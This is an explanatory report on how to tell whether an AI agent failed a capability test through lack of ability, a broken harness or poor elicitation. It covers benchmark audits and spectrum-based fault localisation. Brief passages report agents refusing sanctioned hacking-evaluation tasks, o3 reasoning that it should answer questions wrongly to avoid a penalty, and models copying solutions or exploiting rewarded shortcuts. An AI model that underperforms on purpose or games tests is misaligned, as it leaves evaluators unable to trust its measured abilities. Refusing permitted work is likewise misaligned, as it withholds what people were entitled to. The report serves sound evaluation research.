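# Diagnosing a failed AI capability test: can spectrum-based fault localisation separate missing ability from harness error?

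## What can make a model fail a capability test?

A capability test gives an AI model a task and records whether the model completes it. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers use these tests to compare models, track progress, and judge whether a model could do something dangerous. Older tests were mostly lists of questions with an answer key. Many current ones give the model a working computer and a task to do on it, such as fixing a bug, filling in a form or reproducing the results of a scientific paper. A model set up to take an action, receive the result and then choose its next action is called an agent. When an agent fails, the cause can be hard to identify because the run depends on a lot of software besides the model.

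Take an invented but ordinary case. An agent has a folder of invoices to add up. It opens every file, does the sum correctly, and finishes with a message that gives the right total. A scoring program then looks for a file called total.txt in a results folder, finds nothing there, and records a fail. That record fits several quite different stories:

- The instructions asked for a file, and the model left that step out.
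- The instructions never mentioned a file, although the scoring program needs one.
- The model did issue a command to save the file, and the software that carries out its commands dropped it.
- The results folder was read-only.
- The file exists, but the scoring program looks in the wrong folder.
- The model nearly always saves its work, and on this attempt happened not to.

A model can get a zero on a run because it skipped the last step of the job or because the scoring program looked in the wrong folder. Regularly skipping the last step is a real weakness that anyone thinking of using the model would want to know about, but a zero caused by the scoring program is no evidence of a weakness.

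### From task text to score

Someone first writes instructions covering the task, its rules and where to leave the result. A program called the scaffold sends the model these instructions and a list of tools it may use. The model replies with text, which may include a request, such as to run a command or open a web page. The scaffold extracts the request and carries it out in the environment, meaning the virtual machine, files, websites or simulated customers that the model works on. The scaffold then returns the output to the model, and the loop repeats until the model stops or the run reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Finally, the grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, inspects what the run left behind and decides whether the run passed.

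A failure can start in the model's ability, the instructions, the scaffold, the environment or the grader. In this report, the harness is everything except the model, but researchers don't all use the word that way. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for the scaffold, leaving out the environment and the success criteria. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hosts the run and handles grading, and treats the scaffold as separate.

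A model can fail a test through a fault of its own, such as repeating an action that isn't working. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a test of office software that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". They count this as a genuine failure, but they are judging the agent, which is the model and its scaffold together, so the case doesn't quite isolate the model.

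Faulty instructions usually omit something the model needs. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) give the example of a task text that leaves out a file path the grader assumes, so the test measures guesswork. Instructions can also conflict. Kirgis and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the task text instructed the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible.

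Scaffold faults are often plain bugs. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, gives the example of agent code that formats the prompt wrongly and cuts off part of the task description, so the model fails without having received the full task.

In a faulty environment, the task is solvable in principle, but the machine, its resources or its network settings keep a valid solution from running reliably. This is roughly the definition in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which sets out a procedure for auditing agent tests. Dong and colleagues found a desktop task that no model could have passed, because it asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine whose power-supply directory was empty. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ported dozens of agent tests to a common format and found tasks in which the simulated events the grader waits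 for never fired, so every run timed out whatever the agent did.

Graders can also score good work incorrectly. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a data-analysis task in which an agent computed and printed the correct answer, 0.61. The program that extracts answers picked up the number 2 from the line of code that rounds to two decimal places, and failed the run. Shi and colleagues report a coding task whose grader checks for particular label strings and log formats that the instructions never specify, so an otherwise correct solution fails. When the grader is itself a language model, its output can also be parsed incorrectly. *DUET* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such grader, which warn that a stray markup tag in its answer makes the parser discard the surrounding text. In one case the score itself was lost, and a run that the grader had praised as excellent was recorded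 with a middling default score.

These parts are not always easy to tell apart. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at the lab Transluce who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. The missing packages could count as part of the scaffold or the environment, and a stricter evaluator might argue that a competent agent would have installed them itself.

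### Three diagnoses

To decide what to do next, an evaluator needs to choose between three diagnoses. The model may lack the ability the task requires, and so fail even when given a fair chance to show it (what counts as a fair chance is itself a hard question). The harness may be broken, so that a run fails even though the model did, or could have done, what the task requires. Or the harness may work as designed but fail to draw out, or "elicit", an ability the model has. Evaluators call this third case an elicitation failure.

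Elicitation failures are the least intuitive of these. In the invoice example, suppose the instructions name the file, the folder accepts it and the grader looks in the right place, but the scaffold's standing prompt tells the model to answer the user in chat. The model does so, although it can save files and nothing is broken. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes similar cases in the records of agents attempting hacking exercises. Some agents refused the task because of their safety training, some gave up early and asked for help, and some often failed to call a tool although the scaffold told them to call one every turn. Kirgis and colleagues cite a stranger example from the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because good results would bring a penalty.

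Each diagnosis calls for different work. If the ability is missing, the failure stays in the score, and only a better model will remove it. If the harness is broken, the evaluator repairs it and reruns the task, or drops the task. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, scoring-function errors or easy ways to cheat. After an elicitation failure, the evaluator changes the prompt, the tools, the token budget or the whole scaffold, or trains the model further, and tries again. The old score remains valid, but only for the setup that produced it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes any claim of ability that leaves out how the testers elicited it as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

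METR's 2024 guidelines for evaluators instead classify failures by how easy they are to fix. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works across tasks, "real" ones have no obvious fix, and "tradeoffs" are failures where the fix for one task may hurt performance on another, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. The guidelines recommend fixing spurious failures or counting those runs as successes, and leaving real failures in the results after a good-faith effort to remove them. A crashed server and an ethical refusal both count as spurious, so the label gives little information about where the fault lies. This is reasonable for producing a single estimate of how capable a model might become with moderate effort, since both corrections raise the score, but it is less useful to the person who has to make the repair. METR also described its recommendations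 as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. *Model or Harness*, a later classification of agent failures, focuses on which repair is needed, since the same visible failure may call for more training of the model, a better scaffold, a redesigned environment or a corrected benchmark.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

In a safety evaluation, the dangerous mistake is to read a harness error or an elicitation failure as a missing ability, because developers use tests to argue that a model cannot, for example, carry out serious cyberattacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes a policy under which the developer tests a model in depth only if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability. The in-depth tests use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating the model.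 Under such a policy, if a model fails the preliminary tests because of a harness error or an elicitation failure, the developer stops before running the tests that could reveal the ability.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Meta ran some of its cyber evaluations with very poor elicitation. When other researchers redid them with more care, performance on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to have dangerous cyber abilities, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that, and the argument built on them was wrong. A decent setup can also go out of date. AISI, working with the company Irregular, found that since November 2025 frontier models have been able to make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical cyber evaluations allow, and that they solved some tasks for the first time with the extra budget.

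Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a genuine failure as a glitch. They will then credit the model with an ability it lacks, and the developer may hold back or restrict a harmless model. METR's guidelines accept more risk of this mistake by telling evaluators not to use their discretion to lower the total score when choosing which runs to exclude or repeat.

A faulty test setup can produce a wrong ranking on a leaderboard. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, provides an unusually complete example. In late 2025 the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on it with the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and it scored 78%. Carlini also found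 that some correct answers had been marked wrong because of tiny floating-point differences or because the question could be read in more than one way, and that one task depended on a download that no longer existed. The score was 95% once these problems were repaired or removed, as the team explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The agent still failed two tasks because it could not sort out software dependencies and identify the relevant results.

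All three diagnoses therefore applied to one model on one benchmark, and the original 42% score didn't show how much each contributed. The choice of scaffold also changed the ranking. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51% with CORE-Agent, ahead of Opus 4.5. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 leads by 78% to 42%. A reader who saw only the CORE-Agent scores would have picked the older model, which cost more than twice as much per run. The team wasn't sure why the scaffold mattered so much for Opus 4.5. Perhaps Anthropic had tuned the model to work with Claude Code, or perhaps CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

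The same episode shows how a harness fault can stay hidden. When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%. Hardly anyone noticed the grading errors, because a grader that rejects a correct answer has no visible effect until an agent produces one.

### The same test can pass once and fail once

A language model can give different replies to the same text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to these probabilities. In a run of thousands of tokens, one different pick near the start can lead to a different command, then a different file, and finally a different verdict, even if the model, task and harness stay the same. Anthropic runs several trials of each task for this reason.

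Zhang and colleagues ran every task four times in each setup. MiniMax M3, an openly available model, had an average success rate of 63% on 45 software-repair tasks in the scaffold OpenCode, but it solved 82% of them at least once in four attempts. A single run could therefore have either passed or failed on a fair number of those tasks.

Whether results vary or a failure repeats across runs doesn't reliably show whether the model or the harness is at fault. In the case of the 0.61 that became a 2, another run performed the same computation, laid out its output a little differently, and passed. The grader had the same weakness both times, but only one of the runs triggered it. METR treats very uneven scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, as a warning sign, and lists possible causes including ambiguous instructions, occasional crashes, poor elicitation and lucky guesses.

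### Can the pattern of passes and failures settle it?

Evaluators can often find the cause of a failure by reading the transcript, the full record of what the agent did and what came back, but this is slow. AISI's study of hacking exercises produced 6,390 attempts, many with transcripts as long as a novel. When Kirgis and colleagues checked a benchmark of simulated airline customer service, they first used the pattern of passes and failures alone to find suspect tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since such tasks are more likely to be faulty. They still had to read the logs to find out what was wrong.

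Spectrum-based fault localisation is a software debugging method that records which parts of a program each passing or failing test uses, then ranks the parts by how strongly their use correlates with failure. The question is whether, in an AI evaluation, it can distinguish a model that lacks an ability from a harness that is broken or does not bring the ability out. There are two obvious reasons for doubt. The model under test is used in every run, so its presence cannot distinguish passes from failures. A run can also fail by chance when nothing about the setup has changed.

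## How often is a recorded failure not the model's fault?

Before opening the transcript of a failed run, an evaluator needs some idea of how likely it is that the harness caused the failure. Several teams have tried to estimate this by reviewing failed runs or the tasks behind them. Their figures range from 5% to 80%, mostly because they counted different things and chose their samples differently.

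### 150 failed computer-use runs

The most direct measurement comes from Dong and colleagues, who in July 2026 audited 150 computer-use agent runs that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. These agents operate websites and desktop programs through the screen, much as a person would. Dong and colleagues checked only the saved records to see whether each failure was real.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, each read the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots for every run and chose one of four labels. A run was a genuine failure if the agent had not done the task, a grader error if the agent had done it but the checker rejected the result, a broken task if nobody could have completed it as supplied, and unclear if the record didn't show which of these applied. For genuine failures, the models also diagnosed what the agent did wrong. Two groups of people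 then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the label or the diagnosis, plus 30 on which they agreed. A majority vote settled disagreements between the human groups. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given.

By this count 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Grader errors made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks 4.7%. The rate differed a good deal between benchmarks:

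| Benchmark | What the agent works on | Failed runs checked | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Self-hosted copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Office forms and records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
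| AssistantBench | The live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena run, the agent had to identify which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the grader marked the run as a failure. In an AssistantBench run, an agent searching for a restaurant got an error from DuckDuckGo, then tried Google and got a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. That run gives almost no evidence about whether the model could have found the restaurant.

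The differences between benchmarks make sense. WorkArena's grader looks up fields in a database, so it is unlikely to reject a correct answer for its wording, while AssistantBench depends on websites that its designers don't control. But the samples are small. The same interval formula gives 0 to 14% for WorkArena and 10 to 42% for WebArena, so the true rates could be equal.

Even a failure classified as genuine in this audit may be partly caused by the scaffold. One diagnosis, which covers six runs, applies both when the model fills in a tool request wrongly and when the scaffold doesn't allow the necessary action. In the largest group, 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. A scaffold that flagged the unchanged screen might have prevented some of these failures, but nobody tested this.

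Auditors can therefore mistake elicitation failures for genuine ones. AssistantBench's prompt instructs agents not to guess. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found that this instruction sometimes led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold an answer even when it had found the right information. An auditor who sees no answer will reasonably label the run a genuine failure. Kirgis and colleagues note that in many agent evaluations, tool-use errors occur in more than half of failed tasks, and some of those errors may come from the tools or the instructions for using them. The 15.3% is thus an estimate for harness errors, and the share of elicitation failures is unknown.

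### Why ProbeAgent's figure is so much lower

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classes 95.0% of 940 agent failures as substantive, 3.1% as harness-related (meaning the scaffold alone) and 1.9% as formatting problems. The tasks had already been strictly filtered, which may be why the error rate looks like a third of that in the computer-use audit.

ProbeAgent builds new test tasks from existing benchmark tasks to study how agents fail. It admits a task only if a reference solution passes, an agent that does nothing fails, and a separate model that reviews the instructions and the grader finds no serious fault. Over 1,451 rounds, the first two checks rejected 349 tasks and the reviewing model rejected another 638, so about two thirds of the rounds ended in rejection. The reviewing model reported a grader with an unstated requirement in 255 rounds and instructions that omitted a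 necessary rule in 220. Faults of this kind produce wrong verdicts on ordinary benchmarks, and the 5% is what remained after Huang and colleagues had removed most of them.

The studies also use different units. Dong and colleagues counted runs, whereas Huang and colleagues counted diagnosed errors, and a single failed run can contain several errors.

Some tasks were still flawed after filtering. Huang and colleagues checked a random 20 of the generated environments by hand and found one with a wrong expected answer. Six of the 20, or 30%, had either a wrong answer or an ambiguity about the output format, such as a grader that required exact spacing not specified in the instructions. Flaws can be this common even though only 1.9% of failures were about format, because most agents may happen to guess the format or go wrong long before it matters.

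### Audits that count flawed tasks

Most of the larger audits count flawed tasks, because this requires no runs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to read the instructions, environment and grading code of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Claude flagged a major issue, defined in the rubric as one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor issues in a further 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 20.6% across 23 benchmarks of agents and tool use, 14.1% for coding, and above 41% for both medicine and safety.

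The auditor's findings only partly match the faults that people have identified. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently proposed a batch of repairs, from which Wang and colleagues extracted 21 separate issues. Their auditor, here an older model with access to records of past runs, found 14 of them. On the bioinformatics benchmark BixBench, half of its findings exactly matched an issue on an expert-made list, and 71% matched at least partly. Some of the unmatched findings may be real defects that the experts missed. Still, nobody has confirmed the auditor's verdicts on most of the 8,819 tasks behind the 25.7%, and it could easily have both missed faults and invented them. Some of the grading faults also favour the tested model, because the same category includes tests that accept plainly wrong output.

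Wang and colleagues found that dropping the tasks with issues raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. We would expect this if agents were wrongly failed on flawed tasks. It could also happen if complicated tasks are harder and the auditor is more likely to flag them.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed over several rounds. They used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment with one another, and found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's creators accepted. In one task, the agent must save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a text code for chemical structures, but the grader searches the file for drug names such as "Foscarnet",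 so any agent that follows the instructions fails. In BixBench, experts had rechecked 50 tasks and revised 17 (34%). The models' combined findings exactly matched 83.3% of the separate issues in those revisions.

After the screening described in the previous section, Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench Airline to be flawed. In nine tasks the expected actions broke the airline's written policy, in eight the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous, and in eight there was a database or grading error. When they recalculated the scores of 13 models without these tasks, the average chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

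Exactly half of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, so the agents' score on those tasks was twice 20.8 minus 40.0, or 1.6%. If the flawed tasks, once repaired, were as hard as the sound ones, the overall score would be 40.0%. The flaws would then account for 19.2 of the 79.2 points by which the agents fell short of a perfect score, or about 24%. The share is below half because the agents would have failed many of the flawed tasks anyway. Even this estimate may be too high, since the screening made Kirgis and colleagues more likely to notice flaws in tasks with very low scores.

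They also compared their list with one from a team at Amazon, which had checked the same 50 tasks by hand and flagged 24. The two lists shared 20 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. The share of this benchmark judged flawed therefore ranges from 48% to 70%, depending on who does the checking.

### Strong models and the tasks they leave over

In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a real bug report and the relevant code, and must write a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each candidate task, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

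OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other flaws.

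One of the problems comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so they crash before checking a correct fix that uses another name. Another comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original fix addressed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the task description covers only one, so models often fix that one and fail.

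The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound, but nobody has checked the others to the same standard.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, marked 34.1%.

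CORE-Bench is a more extreme case. Claude Opus 4.5's final gain there, from 78% to 95%, came from correcting the benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one, which left two failures. These counts and the exact scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard imply that the benchmark had 45 tasks and that the agent originally failed ten. So eight of its ten recorded failures, or 80%, were the benchmark's fault.

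To allow for variation, the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the three results. When the three results were identical, the interval had no width, so the grader penalised tiny floating-point differences.

Why would the rate be 80% here and 15% in the computer-use audit? The quality of the grader is part of it, but so is the strength of the agent. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks whose grader rejects correct work on one task in ten. A weak agent does 20 tasks correctly and the grader rejects two of them. The record shows 82 failures, of which two, or 2.4%, are wrong. A strong agent does 90 correctly and loses nine to the grader. Its record shows 19 failures, and nine of those, or 47%, are wrong. In general, if the agent does a share *p* of the tasks correctly and the grader rejects a share *q* of correct work, the share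 of recorded failures that are wrong is

*qp* / (1 − *p* + *qp*).

If the grader stays the same while models improve, there are fewer genuine failures, and the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded ones. An estimate of that share from last year's agents will therefore tend to be too low for this year's. This also explains why OpenAI found so many faults among the tasks that o3 couldn't reliably solve.

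### Using a rate as a starting probability

An evaluator can use these rates as the starting probability that a failure verdict is wrong, but needs further evidence to diagnose a particular run. Suppose the agent's last message appears to contain the right answer, and that this happens four times as often when the verdict is wrong as when the failure is genuine (an invented figure). If the starting probability is 15.3%, the odds of a wrong verdict are about 18 to 100. The evidence multiplies those odds by four, to 72 to 100, which is a probability of 42%. With the same evidence, a starting probability of 5% rises only to 17%, and one of 59% rises to 85%.

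The choice of starting figure therefore matters as much as a fairly strong piece of evidence. For an ordinary failure by a middling agent on a public computer-use benchmark, 15% is sensible. For tasks that have passed a filter like ProbeAgent's, 5% is closer. When a strong model keeps failing a task that nobody has audited, the figure should be much higher, perhaps near 50%, though the 59.4% from SWE-bench Verified is a rate of flawed tasks, and some of those failures would have happened even without the flaws.

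All of these numbers are uncertain, partly because the people and models doing the checking often disagree. On the 104 computer-use runs that both people and models labelled, the share of verdicts judged wrong was 7.7%, 13.5%, 13.5% and 20.2% across the four sets of labels. Dong and colleagues also measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups, but only 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. These runs included every case on which the models had disagreed, so they were harder than average. The number of grader errors found also depends on the evidence in the record. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model's count fell from 14 to 8 and the other's from 10 to 6, so an evaluator with only text logs would have missed nearly half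 of the errors each model had found.

Only one audit cited here estimated how often verdicts were wrong from a broad sample of failed runs on existing benchmarks. Its five benchmarks all involve operating websites or desktop software, and none measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help make a weapon. A wrong diagnosis matters most in tests of these dangerous abilities, but evaluators have to use an error rate estimated from other kinds of test.

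Because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, they also could not detect runs that passed but should have failed. Such runs are not rare. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. In 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, OpenAI's engineers most often picked as the main problem tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass, against 4.1% for the agent pipeline. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The reviewing model in Huang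 and colleagues' system found a rewarded shortcut in 565 of the 1,451 building rounds, more often than any other fault.

An evaluator can't correct a benchmark score just by turning 15% of the failures into passes, because some of the original passes may be undeserved too. On a test with 50 passes and 50 failures, that change would raise the score from 50% to about 58%. If eight of the original passes were undeserved, the correct score would still be about 50%.

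## How does spectrum-based fault localisation find a faulty component?

An evaluator can use an error rate like 15% to estimate how often verdicts will be wrong, but not to find which part of the harness to repair. Programmers have the same problem on a larger scale, because a program can have hundreds of thousands of lines, and any line that ran during a failed test could be responsible.

Spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL) produces a ranked list of suspect parts of a program, which the programmer checks from the top. It is named after the program spectrum, a record of which parts a run used. In *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016) credit Collofello and Cousins with the first version, which compared the stretches of code used by one failing test with those used by passing tests. Tarantula, probably the best-known formula, came in the early 2000s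 from a tool that coloured each line of a program by how suspicious it looked.

The method does not require a description of how the program should work internally. This makes it attractive for testing language models, because nobody has such a description for them.

### From test runs to a score

The engineer first chooses what counts as a component, such as a line, a function or a whole file, and then builds an activity matrix, a table with one row per run and one column per component. A cell contains 1 if the run used the component and 0 if it didn't. A separate column, the outcome vector, records which runs failed. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, describe the task as finding the component whose column most resembles the outcome vector.

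To measure the resemblance, the engineer sorts the runs into four groups for each component: failing runs that used it, passing runs that used it, failing runs that didn't use it, and passing runs that didn't use it. Suppose there are *F* failing runs and *P* passing runs in total, and that *f* of the failing runs and *p* of the passing runs used the component. The four counts are then *f*, *p*, *F* − *f* and *P* − *p*. A formula turns them into a suspiciousness score, and researchers have proposed dozens of formulas. Two of the most studied are:

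Tarantula = (*f*/*F*) / (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*)

Ochiai = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

Tarantula scores a component by comparing the share of failing runs that used it with the share of passing runs that did. The score is 0.5 if the two shares are equal and 1 if no passing run used the component, whether it appeared in every failing run or only one.

Ochiai, which Abreu and colleagues borrowed from molecular biology, multiplies the share of all failures that involved the component, *f*/*F*, by the share of the component's runs that failed, *f*/(*f* + *p*). The square root of that product is the formula above. A component scores close to 1 only if it was present in most of the failures and absent from most of the passes.

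Ochiai depends more on failing runs than on passing ones. Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues (2009) argue in *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization* that this suits software, because faulty code can run without causing a failure, whereas every failure involves a fault.

### A character counter with two faulty lines

*Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis* (Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, 2011) uses a small program that counts the capital letters, digits and other printable characters in a text. The program has eight statements, c1 to c8, and two are faulty. Statement c5 adds 2 to the digit count for every digit, and c7 adds 2 to the count of other characters, when both should add 1.

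There are five tests. Judging by the lines that run, the text in t1 has a capital letter and something like a comma, t2 has a capital letter and a digit, t3 has only an unprintable character such as a tab, t4 has a digit and an unprintable character, and t5 is empty. This is the activity matrix, with the outcomes on the right:

| Test | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 | c7 | c8 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
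| t1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| t2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fail |
| t3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pass |
| t4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fail |
| t5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Pass |

Take c5. It ran in two of the three failing tests and in neither of the passing ones, so *f* is 2 and *p* is 0. Its Ochiai score is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Its Tarantula score is (2/3)/(2/3 + 0), or 1. The same arithmetic for every statement gives this ranking, in order of Ochiai score:

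| Statement | What it does | Failing tests that ran it (of 3) | Passing tests that ran it (of 2) | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2 | Checks for a capital letter | 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| c4 | Checks for a digit | 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| c3 | Adds 1 to the letter count | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| **c5** | **Adds 2 to the digit count (faulty)** | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| c1 | Reads the next character | 3 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
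| c8 | Prints the counts | 3 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| c6 | Checks for a printable character | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| **c7** | **Adds 2 to the count of others (faulty)** | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A programmer who follows the Ochiai list will inspect at least two healthy statements, c2 and c4, before reaching a faulty one. The healthy c3 ties with the faulty c5, so the programmer may well inspect c3 first too. The other faulty statement ranks last. Tarantula does better here, with both faults among its top three. But it would have given the same perfect score to any line that ran in one failing test and no passing ones, and a large program can have many such lines.

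The healthy statements c2 and c4 score high because the program has to go through them to reach c5 or c7. Both therefore run in every failing test, and t3 is the only passing test that runs them. The healthy statement c3 scores high because of the choice of tests. Both texts with a capital letter also happened to contain a character that the program miscounts. If a sixth test contained only capital letters, c3 would run, the test would pass, and c3's Ochiai score would fall from 0.82 to 0.67 without any change to c3 itself.

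A suspiciousness score therefore measures association, and a high score doesn't show that a component caused the failure. In their 2009 paper, Abreu and colleagues describe the method as finding "statistical coincidences" between failures and the activity of parts of the system. To establish the cause, somebody has to read and understand the suspect line, or change it and see whether the failure goes away.

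### Components that always appear together

The columns for c2 and c4 are identical, as are those for c1 and c8. Components with identical columns form an ambiguity group. They have the same four counts, so any SBFL formula must give them the same score.

New tests can sometimes separate components. A text with only capital letters would separate c2 from c4, because the program never checks whether a character is a digit once it has recognised a capital letter. But c1 and c8 run on every text, even an empty one, so no text can separate them.

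A component's score is also uninformative if every run uses that component. In that case *f* equals *F* and *p* equals *P*, so Tarantula is always 0.5 and Ochiai reduces to √(*F*/(*F* + *P*)), the square root of the overall failure rate. For c1 and c8 that is √0.6, or 0.77. More tests would change this score only by changing the overall failure rate, so the score can't show whether c1 is faulty. The same applies to the model in a capability test when every run uses it.

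Components can also tie without being in an ambiguity group. The statements c3 and c5 have the same counts, but c3 ran in t1 and t2 while c5 ran in t2 and t4. That difference doesn't affect their scores because the formulas use only the totals. Such ties are common when there are few tests. With three failing and two passing tests, only 12 combinations of *f* and *p* are possible, so a program with thousands of lines is bound to have large groups of tied lines. Keller, Grunske and colleagues point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Spectrum-Based Fault Localization Techniques* that the programmer then has to inspect the tied lines in random order.

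### More than one fault

Ochiai ranks c7 last because c7 was involved in only one of the three failures. If a single fault caused every failure, this would be a good reason to doubt that c7 was faulty. With two faults, the low rank is misleading because neither fault has to be involved in every failure.

One remedy is to repair the first fault found and start again. If the programmer reaches c5 and corrects it, t2 and t4 pass and only t1 still fails. The statement c7 ran only in t1, so its Ochiai score rises from 0.58 to 1 and it moves from last place to first. Keller and colleagues cite work by DiGiuseppe and Jones that recommends this process, because some faults can't be located at all while others are present.

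Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues instead consider combinations of faults. We assume for now that a faulty statement always makes the test fail. Then c1, c2, c4, c6 and c8 can't be faulty, because they all ran in t3, which passed. That leaves c3, c5 and c7. Of these, only c5 ran in t4, which failed, so c5 must be faulty. But c5 didn't run in t1, so either c3 or c7 must have caused that failure. The faulty pair is therefore either c5 and c3 or c5 and c7. If all statements were equally likely to be faulty at the start, each pair has a probability of 50%.

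This diagnosis is much better than the Ochiai ranking, though both use the same data. It identifies c5 for certain and leaves one question open, but it requires a lot of computation. Eight statements can be healthy or faulty in 256 combinations, and each extra statement doubles that number, so for real programs Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues keep only the most probable combinations.

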